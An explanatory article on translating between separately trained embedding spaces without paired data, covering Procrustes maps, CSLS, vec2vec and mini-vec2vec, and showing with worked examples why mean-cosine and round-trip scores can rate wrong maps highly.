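# Checking the quality of an embedding translation without ground-truth pairs

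## What an embedding translation is and what it means to get it right

An embedding is a vector, usually a list of several hundred numbers, that a machine-learning model uses to represent a word, a term or a longer text. Models learn these vectors from large collections of data, so that items with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A vector's nearest neighbour in a set is the member with the highest cosine similarity to it.

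Vectors from two separately trained models usually cannot be compared in this way, even when they represent the same text. An embedding translation is a function that fixes this by mapping vectors from one model's space into the other's, so that the vector for "horse" lands near the other model's vector for "horse", or for "cheval" if the second model learned from French. Fitting and grading such a function is routine with ground-truth pairs (two vectors, one from each space, known to represent the same item). The task is harder without pairs, but researchers have found that they can often learn a good function from two unpaired sets of vectors. They cannot check it with the obvious test, which needs the missing pairs, so they use internal scores, which are quality measures computed only from the two unpaired sets and the function itself.

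This situation could arise in practice. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings but has none of the documents behind them and cannot query the model that made them. They translated such embeddings into the space of a known model and reconstructed text from the result. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions leaked information about up to 80 percent of a set of 50 emails, as judged by a language model.

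### Why separately trained spaces do not match

The loss functions behind embedding models usually depend only on distances or dot products between vectors, as Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues explain in *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025). Rotating all the vectors about the origin, or reflecting them, leaves every distance and dot product unchanged, so these losses don't favour one orientation over another. Skip-gram vectors, a common kind of word embedding learned by predicting neighbouring words, allow an even wider range of transformations. According to *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025), one can multiply all the word vectors by any invertible matrix and make a compensating change to a second set of vectors, which the model keeps for context words, without changing the likelihood of the data.

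Jha and colleagues measured the mismatch by embedding the same texts with several models and comparing the raw vectors in batches of 8,192. When two models were built on different underlying networks, their vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity close to 0, and the right counterpart ranked past 4,000th on average, about where random ordering would put it. But GTE, E5 and Stella are all built on the network BERT, and between those models the raw vectors identified the right counterpart at least 99 percent of the time.

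Translation is possible because two embedding spaces can have similar geometry even when their coordinates differ. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) illustrates this with principal component analysis, a standard way to flatten vectors into a picture. The pictures are highly similar even though the analysis is fitted separately on each space. Jha and colleagues go further and conjecture that text models trained with the same objective converge on a common structure, close enough to learn a translation without any pairs.

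How similar two models' geometries are depends on the scale. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the distances between pairs of objects in two models' spaces and correlated the two sets of distances. On one dataset the correlation exceeded 0.8 for objects that were close together but fell towards zero for distant ones. Two models may therefore place the same terms near each other but arrange those neighbourhoods differently, in which case rigidly rotating one whole space can only approximate the translation. The results of the linear methods below show that this approximation is often good enough to find the right counterpart.

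### Translation maps and the Procrustes solution

The translation map is the function that takes vectors from one space to the other. Many methods restrict it to a linear map, a matrix W that sends a source vector x to Wx. Many also require W to be orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW is the identity matrix. An orthogonal map is a rotation or reflection, so it leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) favor this restriction because it preserves the quality of the source embeddings and made training more stable.

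Given ground-truth pairs, the best orthogonal map has an exact formula. Write the source vectors as the columns of a matrix X and their counterparts, in the same order, as the columns of Y. The task is to find the orthogonal W that minimises

‖WX − Y‖,

the square root of the summed squared distances between each translated vector and its counterpart. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966. Compute the matrix YXᵀ, factor it by singular value decomposition into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ only stretches along the axes, and set W = UVᵀ. The formula discards the stretching and keeps the turning.

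Maystre and colleagues proved a bound on the error of the best orthogonal map, known as the Procrustes map. If the dot products between items differ across the two spaces by a root-mean-square amount of at most δ, the average squared distance between a mapped vector and its counterpart is at most √(2D)·δ, where D is the number of coordinates. The bound is tight, since they give a case that reaches it, but it is useful only when δ is small. With 768 coordinates, √(2D) is about 39. Two unit vectors at right angles are a squared distance of 2 apart, so the bound guarantees a closer match than that only when δ is below roughly 0.05. The theorem also assumes that the correct pairing is known, so it shows that a good map exists between similar spaces but not whether a procedure that never saw a pair has found it.

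### Hubs, and a similarity that corrects for them

To translate a term with a finished map, one maps its vector into the target space and looks up the nearest target vector. A known defect of this lookup is that, in high-dimensional spaces, some words end up moderately close to many others by chance (*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). Their vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of a great many points, while other vectors are the nearest neighbours of none. The lookup can therefore return a hub for terms that should translate to other words.

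Conneau and colleagues proposed a correction that has become standard, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2cos(Wx, y) − r_T(Wx) − r_S(y)

Here Wx is a translated source vector and y is a candidate target vector. The term r_T(Wx) is the average cosine similarity between Wx and its K nearest target vectors, which measures how crowded the target space is around Wx. Similarly, r_S(y) is the average cosine similarity between y and its K nearest translated source vectors, which is large when y is a hub. The factor of 2 balances the two subtractions. Conneau and colleagues set K to 10 and found essentially the same results with 5 or 50.

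In an invented example, a translated word has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with a hub and 0.66 with its true counterpart, so plain nearest-neighbour lookup picks the hub. Let r_T be 0.60, and let r_S be 0.65 for the hub and 0.50 for the counterpart. The hub then scores 1.40 − 0.60 − 0.65 = 0.15 and the counterpart scores 1.32 − 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.22, so lookup now picks the counterpart. The r_T term is the same for both candidates, so it does not affect this choice. It matters when one starts from a target vector and compares source vectors, and therefore when one looks for mutual nearest neighbours, which are a translated source vector and a target vector that are each other's nearest neighbour.

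Conneau and colleagues fitted a Procrustes map on a dictionary of 5,000 source words. Changing only the lookup rule raised the share of words translated correctly from 77.4 to 81.4 percent for English to Spanish and from 22.1 to 29.3 percent for English to Esperanto.

### Learning a map without pairs

Much of the later work stems from Conneau and colleagues, who began with adversarial training, in which the map W is trained against a discriminator. The discriminator is a small neural network that receives a vector and outputs the probability that it is a translated source vector and not a genuine target vector. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and adjusting W so that the discriminator fails. If all goes well, the translated cloud ends up lying roughly over the target cloud. To refine W, the procedure then takes the most frequent words, keeps only those that are mutual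 nearest neighbours under CSLS, treats them as ground-truth pairs and computes the Procrustes solution from them. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that alignment between models correlates strongly with word frequency, which supports the preference for frequent words. Conneau and colleagues' refined map matched one fitted on a real dictionary for English to Spanish (81.7 against 81.4 percent) but fell short for English to Russian (44.0 against 51.7 percent).

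Jha and colleagues extended the idea from words to whole texts with a system named vec2vec. Texts are harder because they have no closed vocabulary. The two training sets came from different texts, so a source vector generally had no exact counterpart among the target vectors. The map is nonlinear. Each model has an input adapter, which feeds a shared network that produces a common internal representation, and an output adapter, which maps that representation into the model's space. Discriminators work on both the internal representations and the final vectors. Three further penalties discourage the map from matching the clouds overall while mixing up individual items. The first penalizes changes to a vector after it goes into the common representation and back to its own space, the second penalizes changes after a full round trip through the other model's space, and the third penalizes changes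 in the dot products between items. Among five text models, in all twenty directions, the translations found the exact counterpart 82 to 100 percent of the time. With CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, the range was 0 to 72 percent. Because training optimizes round trips and dot products directly, a good score on either afterwards is weaker evidence than it would be for a map trained without them.

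Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, dropped adversarial training. His method subtracts the mean from each set of vectors and scales every vector to length 1, steps that Bangachev and colleagues also found to improve alignment consistently. It then groups each set into 20 clusters and makes a table of how similar each cluster centre is to the others in its own space. It searches over permutations for the assignment of source centres to target centres that makes the two tables agree best. Since one such matching is unreliable, the method makes 30 and pools the results. It then describes every vector by its similarities to the matched centres, pairs each source vector with the average of the 50 target vectors whose descriptions are closest, and fits a map to these approximate pairs with the Procrustes formula. To refine the map, the method repeats the pairing in the target space using the translated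 vectors, and blends each new matrix with the old one. Finally, it divides each set into 500 clusters and fits the map once more to their matched centres. On the same twenty directions, Dar reports between 96 and 100 percent correct in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card.

### Measuring accuracy

Those percentages come from ground-truth pairs that the experimenters held back. For each test item, they sort the candidate target vectors by similarity to the translated vector and record the rank of the true counterpart. Top-1 accuracy is the share of items whose counterpart ranks first. Mean rank is the average rank, so 1 is perfect and a random map scores about half the number of candidates. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), which aligns vision models with language models, rescales the average rank to run from 0 for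 a perfect map to 0.5 for a random one. The rescaled score doesn't depend on the number of candidates, which helps when comparing papers because Conneau and colleagues searched among 200,000 target words and Jha and colleagues usually among 8,192 texts.

A translation can have high top-1 accuracy and still have a poor mean rank. For GTE to E5, vec2vec had a top-1 accuracy of 0.99 but a mean rank of 5.19. If 99 percent of the items rank first, the remaining 1 percent must have an average rank of about 420. A few texts were translated very badly, and top-1 accuracy alone would hardly have shown it.

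Jha and colleagues also report the average cosine similarity between translations and their true counterparts, but this figure can mislead even though it uses ground-truth pairs. Their translations from GTE into the space of Qwen, a much larger model, averaged only 0.50 but had a top-1 accuracy of 0.92 among 1,024 candidates. A matching method they ran for comparison, from Granite to GTE, averaged 0.85 with a top-1 accuracy of 0.00. A likely reason, given by Dar, is that all vectors in these spaces share a large component, the mean, which accounts for some 30 to 70 percent of a vector's length. A translation near the mean of the target embeddings is therefore fairly close to all of them, including its true counterpart.

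### Stopping, choosing and certifying

Without held-out pairs, people use an internal score for one of three purposes, each more demanding than the last.

The least demanding use of a score is deciding when to stop training. The score only has to peak at about the same time as accuracy within a single run, so its absolute value doesn't matter. To decide when to stop, Conneau and colleagues used the mean cosine criterion, which is the average similarity between source words and the translations the map proposes for them. They also halved the learning rate whenever this average fell.

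To choose among candidate maps, a score must also correctly rank maps produced from different starting points or settings. Most methods need to make such a choice because training often fails from an unlucky start. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) rotate one cloud of vectors until its dense regions lie over those of the other, score the overlap, repeat from 50 random starts and keep the highest-scoring map. They tested the selected maps by using them to connect the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, the joined classifier was right 96.55 percent of the time, compared with 96.79 percent for a map fitted on 1,024 ground-truth pairs. On the harder CIFAR-100 images, the figures were 31.20 and 34.51 percent. *Platonic Representations in the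 Human Brain* (2026), which uses mini-vec2vec to translate between embeddings of different people's brain activity, also includes a selection step that uses no pairs.

A score that ranks maps perfectly can do the first two jobs well and still fail to certify that the chosen map is right. One map will rank first even when every candidate is wrong, for instance because all the starts led to maps that confuse the same two groups of terms. Certification needs a threshold that right maps reach and wrong maps do not, and the threshold has to hold for a pair of spaces on which nobody has measured accuracy.

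Narayanaswamy and colleagues come close to claiming a score threshold that separates right maps from wrong ones. They write that it is possible to verify whether an alignment is desirable and to keep trying if it is not. They support this by plotting score against accuracy over many trials. When the score counted only close overlaps, it correlated strongly with accuracy among the high-scoring maps. When it also gave credit for looser overlaps, a high score was "necessary but not sufficient" for high accuracy. The plots support the claim for image classifiers of the kind tested, but making them required labelled images. Someone without labels has to take the threshold from other spaces, and needs reason to believe that no wrong map scores as high as the right one in their own spaces either.

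## Average similarity of matched terms

A translation map that works should put each source vector close to some target vector. The mean cosine criterion tests for this. Conneau and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Take the 10,000 most frequent source words and apply the map W to each word's vector x.
2. For each translated vector Wx, find the target word with the highest CSLS similarity and treat it as the translation.
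3. Compute the ordinary cosine similarity between Wx and the vector of that target word.
4. Average the 10,000 cosines.

CSLS picks the pairs, but the score averages their plain cosines. In the earlier hub example, CSLS matches the word to its true counterpart, with a cosine of 0.66, while plain lookup would have matched it to the hub, with a cosine of 0.70. A better lookup rule can therefore lower the score, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same rule.

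Averages also have to cover the same words to be comparable. The 10,000 most frequent words are only 5 percent of the vocabulary that Conneau and colleagues used, and frequent words are the easiest to align, so a map can do well on them and badly on the rest. Text embeddings have no frequency ranking, so one has to draw a sample instead. If the two sets of embeddings come from different texts, even a perfect map can usually only place a vector near that of a similar text. The best attainable score is then below 1, and how far below depends on how many similar texts the target set contains.

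The criterion works most naturally within a single run, where only its rise and fall matter. Tang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Word Embedding using Domain Flow Interpolation*, plotted it over English-to-Japanese training. It was very unstable for an earlier adversarial system and rose smoothly for their own method, which moves the source vectors towards the target through a series of intermediate spaces. They still used a dictionary to decide whether a run had succeeded, requiring more than 5 percent of the translations to be correct.

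### Variants of the criterion

One variant includes only pairs that are mutual nearest neighbours. Conneau and colleagues found that this filter leaves far fewer pairs in refinement, though more accurate ones. They don't apply it in the criterion itself. Doing so can go wrong, as the example below shows, even though a score over reliable pairs sounds more trustworthy than a score over all of them.

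Another variant measures similarity in both spaces. Oprea, Dutta and Assem (2020), in *Unsupervised Word Translation Pairing using Refinement based Point Set Registration*, train a forward map F from source to target and a separate backward map G. They take the 25,000 most frequent source words, choose a translation y for each word x, and use the cosines between Fx and y and between x and Gy. They found this more closely linked to accuracy than the one-way version.

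The second cosine adds information only if F and G are inconsistent. If both maps are orthogonal and G exactly reverses F, applying G to both Fx and y leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the two cosines are equal. Oprea and colleagues keep their maps roughly orthogonal and penalise changes after a round trip, so training pushes the two cosines closer together. For a single orthogonal map used in both directions, this variant is the original criterion computed over more words.

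Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, use distances instead of cosines, and they count from both vocabularies. Their method also has two maps, here called F and G. It alternates between matching each word to its nearest translated neighbour and adjusting the maps to bring the matched words closer. The reconstruction cost is

Σⱼ ‖yⱼ − Fx₍ⱼ₎‖ + Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Gy₍ᵢ₎‖,

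where x₍ⱼ₎ is the source word whose translation lies nearest to the target word yⱼ, and y₍ᵢ₎ is the target word whose translation lies nearest to the source word xᵢ. A lower cost is better. Because the first sum runs over all the target words, a map pays for every target word that it leaves without a neighbour. The mean cosine criterion has no such term, so a map can send many source words to a few targets and ignore the others at no cost.

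### A wrong map with a high score

For example, two agents, A and B, might each handle orders for a shop. Their embeddings have two coordinates and length 1, so each term is a point on the unit circle. A's terms *buy*, *sell*, *ship* and *refund* lie at 0, 50, 120 and 230 degrees. When the two spaces are correctly aligned, B's vectors for the same terms lie at 3, 48, 124 and 228 degrees.

The right map leaves A's vectors where they are. Each one is then within 4 degrees of its counterpart, and the mean cosine is 0.999. Now take a map that is wrong by 120 degrees. With only four terms, plain cosine lookup will do. (CSLS with K set to 1 or 2 picks the same translations.)

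| A's term | Position after the wrong map | Nearest term of B | Angle between them | Cosine | Mutual nearest neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy | 120° | ship (124°) | 4° | 0.998 | yes |
| sell | 170° | ship (124°) | 46° | 0.695 | no |
| ship | 240° | refund (228°) | 12° | 0.978 | yes |
| refund | 350° | buy (3°) | 13° | 0.974 | yes |

Every translation is wrong, and an agent using this map would ship goods when told to buy them. Yet the mean cosine is 0.911 over all four terms and 0.983 over the three mutual pairs. The second mean is higher because the filter removes *sell*, the only term with an obviously bad match and therefore the best evidence that the map is wrong.

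A mean cosine over mutual pairs means little without its coverage, the share of source terms that it counts, because the mean can rise when a map leaves terms unmatched. The right map matches all four terms mutually and scores 0.999 at 100 percent coverage, while the wrong map matches three and scores 0.983 at 75 percent. Counting each unmatched term as zero combines the two numbers and lowers the wrong map's score to 0.738.

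Low coverage doesn't prove that a map is wrong, though. B may have no term for something that A can do, or A may have two near-synonyms whose best match is the same term in B. The mutual filter removes many words even from good maps between languages. Coverage is therefore most useful for comparing maps between the same two sets of terms, because these causes affect every such map in much the same way.

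The reconstruction loss separates the two maps more clearly. If the backward map is the reverse rotation, the loss is 0.38 for the right map and 2.76 for the wrong one. Part of the difference comes from B's *sell*, which the wrong map leaves 58 degrees from the nearest translated term, adding 0.97 to the loss. The rest arises because the loss uses distance instead of cosine. The cosine hardly changes at small angles, so an error of 13 degrees lowers it by less than 0.03, while the distance between the two vectors rises from 0 to 0.23. But someone who had trained only the wrong map would have no other loss to compare with 2.76, and so couldn't tell that it was high.

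### The map chooses its own test pairs

The wrong map scores well because the map being tested also determines the pairs used to test it. The average cosine between its translations and their true counterparts is −0.49, since each translation is more than 110 degrees from its counterpart. But the criterion compares each translation with nearby terms instead of its true counterpart, and in a well-filled space there is usually a term nearby.

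With plain nearest-neighbour lookup, this bias can only raise the mean cosine criterion. The nearest target vector is at least as similar to Wx as the true counterpart is, so the criterion is never lower than the average cosine to the true counterparts. The two are equal when every lookup is right. As the map gets worse, the average cosine to the true counterparts falls, but the lookup finds other vectors closer to Wx, which keep the criterion higher. CSLS loosens this bound slightly because it sometimes passes over the nearest vector, but it still chooses from the neighbours of Wx.

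Refinement makes the problem worse. For vectors of length 1,

‖Wx − y‖² = 2 − 2cos(Wx, y),

so the Procrustes solution for a set of proposed pairs is also the orthogonal map with the highest mean cosine over those pairs. If one then looks up the nearest neighbours again, each new match is at least as close as the old one. With plain lookup and no filter, alternating between these two steps can never lower the mean cosine, whether the pairs are right or wrong. The score after refinement therefore partly measures how long the procedure has been improving that same score.

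Dar describes this behaviour in mini-vec2vec. Its first refinement stage settled at nearly identical cosines from different starting points, and he interprets these solutions as stationary points of an implicit nearest-neighbour matching objective. For the models GTR and GTE, his method with 20 clusters often settled on a solution worse than the best available, and he puts the top-1 accuracy in such failures at about 90 percent. When the score stops rising, refinement has finished, but it may have settled on a wrong map.

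### Inflation by a shared mean

A large component common to all the vectors in a space raises the score further. Suppose each vector has length 1 and consists of a shared part, which makes up a fraction p of its length, and an individual part at right angles to it. If a map carries one model's shared part onto the other's, the cosine between a translated vector and a target vector is

p² + (1 − p²)s,

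where s is the cosine between their individual parts. If the mean makes up 70 percent of a vector's length, the top of Dar's range, the formula gives 0.49 + 0.51s, so two unrelated texts with s = 0 have a cosine of 0.49. To collect this bonus the map only has to get one direction right out of several hundred. If the four terms in the example had such a component, the wrong map's score would rise from 0.911 to 0.955, and the right map's would stay at 0.999.

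The experiments by Jha and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They compared vec2vec with optimal transport, a family of methods that gives each source vector a unit of weight and spreads it over the target vectors to minimise the total cost. They gave this baseline an advantage by supplying embeddings of the same texts in both spaces. The table below lists some of their results for translation into E5, and one of Dar's. Stella, unlike GTR, shares its underlying network with E5. All the cosines here are measured to the true counterpart, so they need ground-truth pairs and are not internal scores.

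| Texts | Translation | Method | Mean cosine to true counterpart | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank among 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | GTR to E5 | vec2vec | 0.83 | 0.84 | 2.88 |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | GTR to E5 | optimal transport | 0.83 | 0.00 | 3,888 |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | Stella to E5 | optimal transport | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | GTR to E5 | mini-vec2vec | 0.49 (centred) | 0.98 | 1.06 |
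| Medical records | GTR to E5 | vec2vec | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1,414 |
| Medical records | GTR to E5 | optimal transport | 0.93 | 0.00 | 4,010 |
| Medical records | Stella to E5 | optimal transport | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In translations from GTR to E5, vec2vec and the optimal transport baseline both reach an average cosine similarity of 0.83. However, vec2vec ranks the right text near the top, while the baseline's ranking is little better than chance, with a mean rank of about 4,096. On medical records, the baseline reaches 0.93, again with a near-random rank. In translations from Stella, the baseline finds every counterpart, but its average similarities are still 0.83 and 0.93.

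The baseline's cosine and rank come from different calculations, so they need to be read with care. For the rank, Jha and colleagues sort the target vectors by how much weight each received. For the cosine, they take the weighted average of the target vectors and compare it with the true counterpart. If the weight is spread across many vectors, this average lies near the mean of the whole target set, which would explain the high cosine. A map that put single vectors in the wrong places would probably not reach 0.93. The baseline does show how high a vector can score while carrying almost no information about which text it came from. Its cosine depends mostly on the target model. On the first set of texts, it is 0.83 or 0.84 into E5 from all four source models, and 0.85 to 0.87 into GTE, whether the matching is perfect or close to random.

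The vec2vec results on medical records involve no such averaging, and they are more worrying for anyone who relies on cosines. The cosine similarity for the same map from GTR to E5 barely changes, from 0.83 on general texts to 0.82 on medical records, but top-1 accuracy falls from 84 percent to 1 percent. This is plausibly because medical records resemble one another, so a translation can be close to its counterpart and still be closer to many other records. An agent whose terms all concern one trade would have a similar problem.

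Jha and colleagues do not report the mean cosine criterion for these maps. With plain lookup, it would have been at least as high as the cosines in the table, because the nearest target vector is never less similar than the true one.

### Why no threshold carries over

A passing mark, say 0.75, chosen from model pairs where the truth is known can't be relied on for other pairs. Jha and colleagues' results show this even for cosines to the true counterpart. From GTE to GTR, vec2vec averages 0.75 and translates 91 percent of texts correctly. From CLIP to GTE it also averages 0.75, but its top-1 accuracy is 0.00 and its mean rank is 2,679.

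Much of this is due to the target spaces. The transport baseline's averaged vectors have a cosine of about 0.70 with the true counterparts in GTR's space and about 0.85 in GTE's. A cosine of 0.75 is therefore better than an uninformative vector near the mean would get in GTR's space, but worse than it would get in GTE's. Even comparing against the baseline isn't a reliable test. From Qwen to GTE, vec2vec averages 0.84 against the baseline's 0.85, yet its top-1 accuracy is 0.88 among 1,024 candidates. Ranking depends on whether the translated vector is closer to its true counterpart than to the other candidates, which is possible even if it is less similar to all of them than the mean is.

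Failed and successful maps also overlap at lower average cosines. When Jha and colleagues retrained the GTE-to-GTR map without the penalty that preserves dot products, its average cosine was 0.58 and its ranking was no better than random. Their successful GTE-to-Qwen map averaged 0.50.

Removing the mean changes the scale of the cosines, but no single threshold works for every pair of models. Dar's centred cosines range from 0.49 to 0.71 over the twenty translation directions, although every map is at least 96 percent accurate. A threshold of 0.60 would reject thirteen of the twenty maps, all of them good. The map from GTR to E5 has a lower cosine than the map from Stella to GTR (0.49 against 0.54) but a higher accuracy (98 percent against 96). The six directions among the BERT-based models GTE, E5 and Stella all score above 0.60, presumably because those models have more similar geometries.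 When models differ more, a nearly rigid map leaves matched embeddings further apart, even if it pairs the texts correctly. Dar also points out that a method such as vec2vec, which can change the geometry, has an advantage on this measure.

### What centring and a random baseline repair

Centring removes the increase in score that comes from matching the two means. It sets p to 0 in the formula above, so unrelated vectors have an average similarity of about 0 and the full range from 0 to 1 is available for differences between individual terms. Centring takes almost no computation and needs no pairs. The mean should come from the terms being scored. If one centres medical records on the mean of a general collection, whatever the records have in common stays in every vector and still inflates the score.

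Centring assumes that the two means correspond. This is reasonable if both sets cover the same mix of subjects, but if A's list is mostly about payments and B's is mostly about delivery, subtracting the means shifts the two sets by different amounts and can spoil a good alignment. Centring also has mixed effects on training. Hoshen and Wolf report that, for the adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues, it was crucial for nearly all non-European languages but gave worse results for European ones. With Arabic, it helped in one direction and made results much worse in the other. One can still centre the embeddings just to compute the score, whether or not training used centring.

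Even after centring, a worthless map scores above 0, because the lookup picks the most similar of many target vectors and some will be similar by chance. If the vectors pointed in evenly scattered directions, a random map with plain lookup would score about 0.14 for 8,192 target vectors with 768 coordinates, and about 0.26 for 200,000 target vectors with 300 coordinates. Real embeddings are unevenly distributed, which can raise these figures, so measuring the baseline score is better than calculating it. This can be done by applying the same lookup to the same terms with several random orthogonal maps and averaging their scores.

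In the four-term example, the floor is 0.863, the mean cosine averaged over all possible rotations. It is this high because no direction on the circle is far from one of B's four terms. The wrong map's 0.911 is only 0.048 above it. Rescaling the scores so that the random average is 0 and a perfect match is 1 gives the right map 0.99 and the wrong map 0.35. This corrects for the number of terms, the number of coordinates and the crowding of the target space, which differ between model pairs and are unrelated to whether the map is right.

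Setting a threshold also requires an estimate of what a correct map would score for the two models, which the random baseline doesn't provide. The random baseline is also too easy to beat. Training usually brings nearby vectors closer together over many rounds, so a trained map will tend to outscore random maps even if it pairs the wrong terms. A fairer comparison is with other trained maps. Hoshen and Wolf run their method 500 times on the 5,000 most frequent words, after reducing the vectors to their 50 main directions of variation, and keep the run with the lowest reconstruction error. They found that runs with errors well below the median almost always produced good solutions. The median run can therefore serve as the baseline, as long as most runs fail and some succeed.

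That condition can fail. Hoshen and Wolf repeated the procedure for English and Spanish without reducing the vectors to 50 directions. Of 500 runs, the one with the lowest reconstruction cost translated 0.0 percent of the words correctly, compared with 82.2 percent from English to Spanish with the reduction.

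## Translating there and back

The mean cosine criterion doesn't settle how close is close enough. A round-trip test seems to avoid this problem because it checks whether a term translated into the other space and back returns as the same term. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) point out in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* that human translators have long used this check. Their system, CycleGAN, uses it to learn to turn images of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras, without paired examples. Jha and colleagues took the idea from this line of work when they built vec2vec.

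### Measuring the return

There are two versions of the check, one for vectors and one for terms. Let F be the map from source to target and G the map back. Cycle consistency is the closeness of a vector to its original after both maps, and the cycle loss measures how far it falls short:

L(F, G) = mean of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ over source vectors x + mean of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖ over target vectors y.

Zhu and colleagues measure the distance by summing the absolute differences between coordinates, while Jha and colleagues use the squared distance. The loss is 0 when every vector returns exactly. Computing it involves no lookup, so the two sets of vectors do not have to cover the same terms.

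Back-translation consistency is the share of terms that return to themselves. It takes four steps:

1. Translate a source term's vector x with F and choose the most similar target term.
2. Discard F(x) and take the target model's own vector y for the chosen term.
3. Translate y with G and choose the most similar source term.
4. Repeat for all source terms and count the share that come back to where they started.

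Discarding F(x) in step 2 makes this a harder test, because F(x) may contain details that no real target vector has, and G could use them to reconstruct x.

### Why an orthogonal map always passes

Many methods learn a single orthogonal matrix W and use its transpose Wᵀ for the way back. For any vector x,

Wᵀ(Wx) = (WᵀW)x = x,

because WᵀW is the identity matrix. The same holds for target vectors, since WWᵀ is also the identity. The cycle loss is therefore exactly 0 for the right map, for a wrong map and for a matrix drawn at random. If W is only roughly orthogonal, the loss measures how far it is from being orthogonal, which has nothing to do with whether it pairs the right terms. More generally, any invertible map passes if one uses its exact inverse for the return.

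In the four-term example, the wrong map rotates every vector by 120 degrees and its transpose rotates it back, so the cycle loss is 0. Choosing a term after each translation helps only a little, because *buy*, *ship* and *refund* still return to themselves. Only *sell* fails, since it translates to *ship*, which translates back to *buy*. Back-translation consistency is 75 percent, even though all four translations are wrong.

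That 75 percent matches the coverage of mutual nearest neighbours in the previous section because an orthogonal map gives the same cosines in both directions. Translating a term there and back therefore recovers it if and only if the term and its translation are mutual nearest neighbours. The same holds for CSLS lookup, because its formula treats the two directions alike. For a single orthogonal map, back-translation consistency adds no information beyond the coverage.

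The score also has a high floor. Suppose a map is worthless, and the similarities between its translations and the target vectors behave like independent random numbers. With n terms on each side, two terms are mutual nearest neighbours if their similarity is the highest of the 2n − 1 similarities that involve either of them. Each of the n² possible pairs has a 1/(2n − 1) chance of being mutual, so about n/2 pairs are mutual and about half the terms return. Hubs lower this figure in real spaces, because many source terms have the same hub as their nearest neighbour and at most one of them can return from it. As with the mean cosine, it is best to measure the floor with random orthogonal maps.

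A wrong map can even get a perfect score. For example, the reflection that sends an angle θ to 120° − θ puts *buy* 4 degrees from B's *ship* and *ship* 3 degrees from B's *buy*. *Sell* and *refund* land 22 degrees from their true counterparts. All four pairs are mutual, so all four terms return, just as they do under the right map. But an agent using this map would swap instructions to buy and to ship.

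### When a return carries information

A round trip can reveal errors if the two maps could have disagreed, for example because they were learned in separate runs with no penalty tying them together. If the map from A to B is off by 120 degrees and a separately learned map back is correct, every vector returns 120 degrees from where it started, and no term returns to itself.

With separate maps, back-translation consistency is also easier to interpret. If a fraction a of terms translate correctly on the way out and a fraction b on the way back, and the errors are unrelated, about ab of the terms return, plus a few whose two errors happen to cancel. A score of 81 percent could therefore come from two maps that are each 90 percent accurate, or from one perfect map and one that is 81 percent accurate. In both cases, the map out is at least 81 percent accurate.

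Separate runs can still make related errors, because both learn from the same two sets of vectors. Suppose the geometry allows two solutions, the right one and one that swaps two groups of terms. If both runs make the swap, the round trip still returns every term to itself. If each run independently finds the right solution with probability 0.8, the round trip succeeds with probability 0.68 (0.64 that both are right plus 0.04 that both are wrong), and a successful trip raises the probability that the outward map is right from 0.80 to 0.94. If each run is equally likely to find either solution, a successful trip leaves that probability at 0.50.

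Held-out vectors, which were not used in training, make the test harder for flexible maps to pass. If F and G are neural networks, they might learn to return the training vectors to where they started without being inverses elsewhere, and held-out vectors would reveal this. Held-out vectors make no difference for an orthogonal map, since the identity above holds for every vector. They also don't help when F and G are inverses but match vectors with the wrong counterparts.

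### Digits that return after changing class

Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) produced this last kind of failure on purpose in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*. They trained a CycleGAN to translate the MNIST handwritten digits into themselves, drawing two random batches from the same collection at each step and treating them as the two domains. The obvious solution is to leave each image unchanged. They then used a separate classifier to label the network's outputs, so they could compare each digit's class before and after translation.

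The network tended to learn a fixed permutation of the classes, for instance turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s, instead of leaving the images unchanged. The output still looked like a normal collection of digits, so it passed the discriminators, and the return map reversed the permutation, so the cycle loss was low. Zhu and colleagues had added that loss because a discriminator alone cannot stop a network from matching inputs to outputs in a random order. The cycle loss rules out maps that merge different inputs, but every one-to-one matching is reversible, so it allows all 3,628,800 permutations of ten classes.

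In a second experiment, Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGANs to translate between two types of brain scan, then mirrored the outputs left to right. The training loss rose only from 0.83 to 1.01. They also compared the outputs with the true counterpart of each scan, using peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels for which higher is better. It fell from 23.8 to 15.4 in one direction and from 26.2 to 15.6 in the other, so the average squared error grew roughly sevenfold and elevenfold. The loss barely distinguished the original outputs from the mirrored ones, even though the true pairs showed a large difference in error. They also prove that this ambiguity is general, which places it among the errors no internal score can detect.

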